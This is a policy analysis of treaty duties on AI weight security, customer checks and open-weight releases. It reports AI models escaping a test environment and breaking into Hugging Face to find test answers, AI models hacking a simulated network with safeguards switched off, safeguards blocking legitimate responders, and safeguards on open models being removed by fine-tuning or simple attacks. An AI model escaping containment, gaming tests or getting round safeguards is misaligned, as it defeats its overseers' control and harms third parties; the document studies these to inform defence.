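Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression raised its compressed size by only 3% to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, made theft harder, but a skilled attacker could undo at least part of the protection. The most promising change was a hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer of the model and survived a short round of fine-tuning, though nobody tried to remove it deliberately. A treaty body could use the watermark to identify which data centre had lost the file, although it wouldn't prevent the theft.

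None of this applies to an employee who walks out with a hard drive, a case that Brown and colleagues exclude. To prevent that kind of theft, a company depends on the SL3 rules about who can copy the weights and which devices can enter the room.

### What the highest level would take

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to describe SL5. It is a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. Security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms contributed to it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chip features.

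Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Only computers in zones called weight enclaves can read the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits the data that can leave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The rooms normally have no windows, and shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off. All wireless devices are banned, and nobody may be inside alone.

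Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge problems with their rules. The rules might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only by courier. Current AI chips also don't meet the requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and chipmakers don't design commercial chips to withstand physical attacks. A private company may also be unable to vet its staff well enough to find a foreign agent without government help.

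SL5 is far more security than a treaty against criminals would need, and it is meant for a different kind of model. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses AI to automate its own research. The models that criminals already misuse answer questions from the public, which a model on a network with no outside connection can't do. RAND says companies would need new, specialised hardware to offer a public service at SL5. For now, a treaty could sensibly require something like an enclave only for models that a developer has decided to keep for internal use.

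### Secrets outside the file

Securing the weights does little good if someone can rebuild the model using its developers' knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

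Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are often small and many people need to know them. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. A limit on outgoing data would not stop such a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, and their experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference. They define five security levels for insights, to be used on top of the levels for weights. The strictest level bans remote work on the most sensitive insights, restricts travel and may require researchers to live on site.

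For most terrorists and criminals, stolen weights are much more useful than stolen training methods. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, a thief with the weights can run the model immediately, while applying a training method takes enough chips, data and engineers. A criminal could still sell the method to a better-equipped buyer. Some techniques used after training are also cheap enough that a small team could use them to improve a model anyone can download.

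A treaty against non-state misuse could leave most AI research unrestricted and require secrecy only for the few cheap techniques that make a public model much more dangerous. Broader secrecy would slow useful science to keep ideas from groups that mostly couldn't use them. A treaty meant to stop rival states would have a stronger reason to protect research ideas, since a state can afford to build a new model using a stolen method.

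### Attackers with better AI

RAND chose its security measures in 2024 on the assumption that skilled attacks need skilled people, and that assumption is becoming unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models can break into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. The network had fairly strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A model first beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

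Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the model's 12 attempts took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Even the median run would cost well under the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attackers. A criminal syndicate with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 runs at the median cost.

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. No defenders were watching the network, whereas a company at SL3 would have people and software looking for intruders. The models also didn't have to get terabytes of data out past a monitored limit.

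Even so, the result is a strong reason not to fix a treaty's security level permanently. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Criminals can't currently buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but if they stole the weights, they could get round most of those safeguards and use the model in their next theft.

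Better AI weakens some defences more than others. It can find software flaws faster, which undermines protections that rely on software having few flaws, but it can't make a cable carry more data than its hardware allows or give one employee a second person's approval key. A thief who breaks in within five hours may still need weeks to transfer the weights out. If criminals are going to have state-level hacking skills, a treaty should probably start from SL3 and add some of the physical protections of SL4, especially separate storage and hardware limits on outgoing data. Where those limits would make a public service unworkable, the developer would need stronger monitoring instead.

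Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Before releasing its best model, a developer could turn off the safeguards, have the model attack the developer's own systems, and fix the weaknesses it finds. A treaty could require this test, and the required standard would then rise automatically as attackers' tools improved.

### Promising a result or a level of care

A treaty could state the duty in two ways. Under a duty of result, a government would be in breach whenever someone stole the weights of a covered model from a company on its territory. Under a duty of conduct, it would have to make its companies reach a specified level of security, and a theft alone would not be a breach.

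A duty of result is easy to write, and it leaves companies free to choose their methods. But it applies only after the weights have been stolen. It also discourages governments from reporting thefts, because they would be admitting a violation. Many thefts might never be discovered anyway, since RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone finds them. And no government could honestly promise to stop the best foreign intelligence services, since RAND thought no company could do so in 2024.

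A duty of conduct applies before anything goes wrong, and inspectors can check it. But companies may follow its list of required measures and still neglect their actual risks, a danger RAND recognises in any detailed framework. Such lists also go out of date, and one written in 2024 would not have allowed for a $168 break-in.

RAND's framework defines SL3 by an outcome, a system that can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and separately lists measures that should achieve it. A treaty could combine the two by putting the outcome in its main text and the measures in a technical annex that experts revise every year. Companies would have to show through realistic test attacks that they met the outcome. They would also have to report any theft quickly, but would not be penalized automatically if they had met the required level. This would still be a duty of conduct, but it would become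 stricter as attackers improved.

### Existing rules and companies' own claims

Two sets of rules already deal with weight security, and both impose duties of conduct. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

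A company that signs the code must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside non-state attackers. That is close to the aim of SL3, although the company sets the exact goal. The code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, recording every device that holds them, restricting access and commissioning outside security tests. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

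California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest protections could comply by describing them publicly and accurately. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, but they must report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A treaty would need a much broader reporting duty, because other countries would want to know about a stolen model before anyone used it.

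Companies' security claims are hard to compare with RAND's levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter security aimed mainly at non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Its standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. It therefore fell short of SL3 on insiders, even though it included a form of the output limits that RAND reserves for higher levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic practices in the lower levels for insights.

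## What customer checks for powerful models would require

A developer that guards its weights perfectly can still sell its service to a criminal who opens an account, so an access duty has to cover customers. Most proposals borrow from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and watch for money laundering and terrorist finance. Some of these rules suit AI better than others, and how well any of them works depends heavily on how many people a company has to check.

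### The bank procedure, step by step

American law requires banks to identify each customer, find the people who really own a corporate customer, assess the risk, monitor the account, keep records and report suspicious activity to the government, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023).

Identification is the easiest step to transfer from banking. A company can show proof of incorporation, a registered office, a list of directors and a tax number, and the people behind it can give their names, dates of birth, nationalities and ID numbers. Egan and Heim expect most companies to have these details ready because their banks already ask for them. An individual chatbot user may have given only an email address. Checking a passport would establish who that person is but not what they intend, and a first-time attacker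 has a clean record.

The second step is to find the real owner, because criminals use shell companies to hide their involvement. American rules count someone as a "beneficial owner" if they exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25% of it. Resellers create a further problem for AI developers, because an account may have an honest owner but be used by someone else. An access duty would therefore have to cover users as well as owners, and require resellers to do the checks that the developer can't.

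A bank assesses a customer's risk by considering their business, country and sources of money. A developer also needs to know what the customer wants to do with the model. For example, a bakery should be investigated if it wants to test the defences of a power grid, but not if it wants help with its accounts. Some refusals are simple. Feldman and colleagues would exclude anyone on the US government's sanctions and terrorism lists or its list of restricted companies, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Such lists work against known offenders, but the untrained loner who worries Chan is probably not on any of them.

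A developer has an advantage over a bank in monitoring customers. A bank sees the amount, date and recipient of a payment and must guess its purpose, while a developer that runs its own service can examine the request itself. But a request to attack a server looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a tester the server's owner has hired, so the developer needs customers to declare a purpose that it can compare with their requests.

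Banks send their reports to a national financial intelligence unit, and 166 of these units exchange information through the Egmont Group. AI has no equivalent, and companies mostly decide for themselves when to contact the authorities. A treaty would need to require each government to name an agency to receive reports and define what companies must report. If the definition were too broad, the agency would receive more reports than it could read.

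Egan and Heim propose that companies keep records of the customers they refuse as well as those they accept. A refused applicant is likely to try a competitor next, so records of refusals could be especially useful if companies shared them. US competition law may restrict such sharing, although US authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause problems. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would also help, because it lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

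The history of customer checks at banks suggests that rules are harder to enforce than to write. For the first decade or so after 1972, American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as "structuring" that Congress made a crime. An attacker could likewise divide a dangerous project among several accounts or AI companies so that no single part looked alarming. Firms that copy a model's abilities spread their questions over many accounts in a similar way.

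The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. These figures don't show how much crime the spending prevented.

### Checking customers who rent chips

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for cloud companies that rent out chips, not for developers that offer a finished model. Both kinds of company can run customer checks, but they see different things and can stop different kinds of misuse.

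| | Cloud company renting out chips | Developer offering a model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical customer | A business that trains or runs its own models | Anyone from a student to a bank |
| What the company can see | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Requests and answers |
| What it can't easily see | The customer's code, data and purpose | The people behind a reseller's account |
| How it can intervene | Cut off the computing | Refuse a request, restrict features or close the account |
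| Misuse it could stop | Training, and running downloaded or stolen weights | Misuse of a closed model |

A cloud company bills by the hour, so it can calculate how much computing a customer has used without looking at the work. Egan and Heim would require full checks once the total approached the amount used to train a model such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the company advance notice. Egan and Heim set the threshold high so that it would affect only a handful of customers. They acknowledge that it would miss smaller models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and their scheme does not cover running finished models.

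That makes the scheme poorly suited to stopping terrorists and criminals, who mostly use models that others have trained. A gang running Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented servers would stay far below the threshold. Yet when someone runs downloaded or stolen weights on rented chips, the cloud company is the only business left that could check the customer. A threshold low enough to include the gang would also include many ordinary firms that run the same model for customer service, and the cloud company couldn't distinguish the gang from those firms by their chip use.

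The United States has tried to introduce broader cloud checks. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department published its proposal three years later (Department of Commerce, 2024). According to a summary by its Bureau of Industry and Security, the duty would have extended to foreign resellers, and the government could have restricted malicious actors' access to American cloud services. Bombach, Brennan and colleagues note in *Cloud Services Compliance* that providers would also have had to monitor and report on foreign users.

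Business groups and technology policy specialists objected. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Washington think tank ITIF doubted that the checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. ITIF also feared that the paperwork would take staff away from finding real attacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) favoured programmes to deter abuse, based on good cybersecurity practice, over identity checks. These objections apply more strongly to skilled attackers than to amateurs, who may be put off by having to give a name.

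The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers in the spring of 2026. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted NVIDIA chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

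A different rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. Until then, American export law had generally not applied to renting out computing power, following a 2009 government opinion discussed in the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. It also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 NVIDIA H100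 chips.

This rule is aimed at rival states, so it would not affect a terrorist's front company that was registered in Europe and rented 20 chips. But the rule requires data centres to learn how to trace ownership, and a treaty against non-state misuse could later use that experience.

### Tiers of access

Checks on a model's users can be more precise because the developer decides what each user may do. The usual design has several tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous abilities.

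Feldman and colleagues propose three layers of customer checks for biological design tools. In the first, a researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar institution, which confirms the person's identity and vouches for the work. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust. In the second, software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and dangerous functions. The third is longer-term monitoring for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared purpose.

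The last two layers depend on what the researcher said at the start. Someone developing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software would flag them, but a reviewer would see the reason and the work could continue. If the same sequences came from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce energy), the reviewer would investigate. Feldman and colleagues insist that a person, not software, should decide whether to withdraw access.

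Their scheme makes good use of checks that universities already carry out when they hire staff and review experiments. Its weakness is that a university wants its researchers to have the best tools and may vouch for them too readily. Feldman and colleagues would counter this by withdrawing access from an entire institution if it repeatedly sponsored people who misused a tool. Hosts would also share a list of excluded users, so that someone banned by one couldn't move to another. A shared list needs a way to appeal, because a single mistake could shut an innocent scientist out of the field.

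*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, starts from the tool instead of the institution. It has four levels of risk and distinguishes between using a tool through a service and receiving the full model.

| Risk of the tool | Example | Who may use it through a service | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
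| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Anyone | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
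| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

The developer might confirm a customer's affiliation by checking an institutional email address. To confirm the customer's reason for wanting access, it would also verify their identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other evidence of scientific work. To confirm a specific project, it would ask for grant documents or contact a colleague. Companies that make DNA to order already go further for their riskiest orders, often requiring a biosafety officer's signature.

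From the second level upwards, the framework has stricter rules for giving people a copy of a model than for letting them use it through a service, because the developer can supervise a service. Some companies already work this way. Anyone can use Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through a service, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download its weights. Deciding which level a tool belongs to is harder. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that best practices for this don't yet exist, and that many developers lack the biosecurity expertise for a full assessment.

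In cybersecurity, the tiers have developed through practice. On 7 April 2026, The Next Web reported, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model so that they could secure their software. Inviting members is a simple customer check, since the company can start with well-known organisations that have something to protect, but it favours large firms and can't grow very far. By the autumn, organisations could apply for Mythos themselves. Because Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, Anthropic can move a customer from one tier to another without training a new model.

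OpenAI chose to admit a larger group. A wider programme helps more defenders, but each additional member is another account that someone could steal or misuse. It is too early to know which approach is safer.

Cybersecurity also lacks the institutions that Feldman and colleagues rely on, and many capable security researchers work alone. Anthropic therefore admits individuals only to its lowest vetted tier. A treaty would probably need to do something similar and let the required evidence vary by field, but in every field require a verified identity, a declared purpose and records of use for anyone who receives a model with weakened safeguards.

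### What the numbers mean for a duty

The results of customer checks depend on how rare attackers are among the people checked, however carefully a company designs the checks. Suppose that a service has 1.2 billion users, about as many as OpenAI has, and that one in a million is malicious, for a total of 1,200. Suppose also that its screening detects 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, and the assumed accuracy is generous.

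The system would flag 1,188 malicious users and about 1.2 million innocent ones. If *b* is the share of users who are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of flagged users who are actually malicious is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that comes to about 0.1%. At ten minutes per case, reviewing everyone would take about 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. The system would need a false alarm rate of about one in a million to be right about even half of the people it flagged.

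Now suppose 100,000 people apply to a restricted tier. Attackers have a particular reason to apply, so assume one applicant in a thousand is malicious. A much cruder check can still be useful here.

| Illustrative figures | Public service | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |
| Malicious people | 1,200 | 100 |
| Malicious people flagged, at 99% detection | 1,188 | 99 |
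| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1.2 million | About 1,000 |
| Innocent people for each malicious one | About 1,010 | About 10 |

A company could review about 1,000 honest applicants by hand. At an hour each, the reviews would take one person a little over half a year. Staff could telephone an applicant's employer or ask for a contract, checks that would be impossible to do for a million people.

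A treaty should require thorough identity and purpose checks for restricted tiers, not for every user of a popular chatbot. When a public service flags possible misuse, its response should be mild. Anthropic could accept diverting queries to a weaker model in up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions because honest users lost little. The same rate would be unacceptable if each flag led to a police report.

A serious objection to stopping there is that most of the documented misuse came through ordinary accounts. A second check on those accounts could help. If the service asked only flagged users for identification and an explanation, and this step also had 99% detection and 1% false alarms, about 12,000 innocent people and 1,176 malicious ones would remain, again a ratio of about ten to one. This calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A malware researcher wrongly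 flagged by the first check may well be flagged by the second. Even so, this is better than requiring identification from all 1.2 billion people.

The detection rates are the least reliable part of these examples. Criminals can learn what a company looks for and prepare a convincing story, and a state-backed group can apply through a genuine business. If detection in the restricted tier fell to 50%, half of the 100 malicious applicants would get in, so vetting can't replace monitoring after admission. It is also important to draw the line between tiers correctly, because if a public model can already give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, careful vetting for the tier above won't prevent that.

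### How people get round the checks

Some people reach a restricted model without facing its customer check. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum gained access to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group kept using the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. The story became public two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that the activity went further.

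The group apparently did little harm, but people with worse intentions could have got in the same way. The incident suggests that an access duty should cover every contractor who can reach a restricted model, not only the organisations that sign up as customers. Each person would need their own login, and the developer would need a current list of everywhere the model runs. When a contractor's staff left or changed jobs, their access would have to end the same day.

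Stolen credentials are a more common problem. Someone who steals a customer's password or API key can use the model under the name of a person who passed the check, or sell the credentials to someone else who will. Improving the original identity check will not solve this problem. Volt Typhoon's use of valid accounts is an example of the same problem in another setting.

Banks have long dealt with stolen card numbers by looking for purchases that don't fit the owner's habits and freezing the card. AI companies can likewise look for signs that a key has been stolen, such as its sudden use in another country or a marketing firm's key being used to write attack programs. They can also make keys expire quickly, tie them to a customer's own network and cap spending. These measures aren't foolproof, and the French-speaking hacktivist of 2026 got round some of them by blending in with the real owners'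 traffic.

Stronger login protection is practical where there are few users. Anthropic already caps the number of users in its two highest cybersecurity tiers, so it would be reasonable to require each of them to log in with a physical security key. Requiring keys for every customer would be costly and unpopular. A customer might also sell access deliberately. A treaty could oblige governments to make selling vetted access a crime, as Congress did with structuring (splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting rules), rather than leave punishment to the company's terms of service.

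### What honest users pay

The most obvious objection to customer checks is the loss of privacy. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* responds to concerns about surveillance by noting that checks by cloud providers would give the government the identities of customers but not the content of their work, and that banks have similar duties. This is a good response for companies that rent out chips, but it works less well for developers, because they monitor the content of conversations and people confide medical and legal problems to chatbots. Limiting identity checks to restricted tiers and flagged accounts would reduce the intrusion. So would storing identity documents separately from conversations, deleting both after a fixed period, and requiring a court order before the police could combine them.

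Researchers in poorer countries may find it harder to prove who they are. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A small laboratory may have no website, and its scientists may use ordinary email accounts. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, but they would also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair to a scientist who has no contacts at a well-known university. Some of the warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest, such as ties to a country of concern, would also apply to many innocent people.

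Several of the specialists Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria that allow for such circumstances. One wanted a person to judge the evidence instead of relying on automated checks, and another participant in the project stressed free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello reasonably argue that a supervised service can widen access. Being free to download a large model is of little use to someone without a computer that can run it, but a web page with a modest identity check may be enough. A treaty could let each government name national academies or health institutes to vouch for local researchers. Without some such arrangement, poorer countries would have little reason to join an agreement that mainly shut out their own scientists.

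The administrative burden is also heavier for small developers. Large cloud companies can afford a compliance department, but a university group that has built a protein design tool may rely on one student who knows how to check applicants, and lose that knowledge when the student graduates. Carter and Butchello therefore want shared platforms that would host tools and check users for many developers.

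Customer checks and safeguards can also obstruct the defenders they are supposed to favour. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials. To investigate, the company's staff first asked leading models from commercial providers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Forlini (2026) covered the episode in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

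OpenAI had been admitting verified defenders to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme since February, so Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, went too far in blaming the lack of any verified route by which responders could get past a leading model's safeguards. But Hugging Face was evidently not in the programme when it needed help, and OpenAI (2026) added it only afterwards. Vetting that takes days is of little use to a company under attack. Hospitals, banks and software hosts should be able to enrol in advance, and a treaty could require developers to run an emergency desk that answers within an hour or two.

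The investigation also found that the attackers were OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards. They had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Customer checks could not have prevented this because no customer was involved. An access duty would also need to cover a developer's internal use, at least when staff switch off safeguards.

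Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, drew a broader conclusion, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. His argument is reasonable where a freely available model is just as good, because a refusal then inconveniences honest customers and barely delays a criminal. It doesn't apply to abilities that only the best closed models have. A sensible access duty would focus on those abilities and relax a restriction once anyone could download a model that does the same thing equally well.

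## Why open-weight releases limit both duties

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither guarding them nor checking customers can do much about that model, because anyone can download the weights without applying. A treaty on weight security and access therefore also needs a rule about publication. That rule is probably the hardest to agree on, because open-weight models also benefit people the treaty is not aimed at.

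### What publication ends

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not take back the copies already downloaded.

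A developer can withdraw a closed model quickly. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

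*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the measures in an earlier framework for frontier AI that fail once a developer publishes a model's weights. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on customer checks, limits on requests and answers, and oversight of where the model runs. All of these require the developer to control the service between the user and the model. After publication, the developer no longer knows who the users are and can't trace an attack to a customer or cut anyone off. It can still issue a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to install it.

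Hardware requirements keep some people from running large open models. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with much less skill can then download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist whose makers fine-tuned them specifically to disable safeguards.

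### How well safeguards survive modification

Trained refusals are the only safeguards inside the weights, so researchers have tried to make them survive further training. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of harmful training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat.

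Earlier researchers repeated the tests of two well-known defences with small changes to the set-up and overturned the original conclusions. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the evaluation to six defences. It points out that the attacker alone decides how long to continue training, so a test that stops after a fixed amount shows little about whether a defence will hold.

In a recent practical case, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks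 failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result agrees with the academic research.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training text, as Anthropic has done, is more promising. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one version on all the text. For another, a strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. Filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of biological threats, and the filtered models withstood thousands of steps of training on harmful material. Tse and colleagues add that filtered models performed just as well on unrelated tasks. A multi-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as training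 did, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, and anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine. The model also had only 6.9 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. OpenAI tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear whether a filter could remove a model's ability to attack computers without removing its ability to defend them.

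Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the altered copies did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has published such a test. The test is a good one because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. At present, whether an open-weight model is safe to publish depends mostly on how limited its abilities are.

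### Four hard cases

A developer may not know that a model is dangerous when it publishes the weights. This nearly happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose cyber abilities grew faster than the company had expected. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4 for the previous version. Z.ai noticed in time to delay publication, but if it had noticed a month later, it could not have undone the release. Users can also raise a model's abilities above the advertised level by fine-tuning it or giving it more time to reason. A treaty can't prevent every surprise, but it could require the developer to warn other governments at once, so that they could alert hospitals, banks and hosting sites. Punishing developers for honest mistakes would encourage them to stay silent.

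Offering the download only to vetted researchers still makes each recipient another possible source of a leak. As an illustration, if each recipient has an independent 0.5% chance of losing the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 recipients and 92% with 500. A treaty should therefore treat such a download as a transfer of weights and require each recipient to protect the file. Few university departments could meet RAND's SL3, the level designed to stop criminal syndicates.

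Researchers could visit the developer instead, or use a model split between their own computers and the developer's server. Casper and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how easily an outsider could reconstruct the part on the server. Developers could also publish encrypted weights that work only with the developer's help, but existing methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights.

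Small biological models are hard to control because an ordinary laboratory can afford to run and retrain them. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, deliberately excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out tests of whether further training can restore the missing abilities. *ViroBench* (2026) found that another model, AIDO.DNA-7B, classified viruses well although its training data contained no viral sequences. It may have learned from remnants of ancient viruses in the genomes of other organisms. Classifying a virus is much easier than designing one, but the result shows that excluding data doesn't always prevent a model from gaining related abilities. A treaty should restrict only the few most dangerous models, based on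 their abilities rather than their size, since biologists publish models so that others can check and extend their work.

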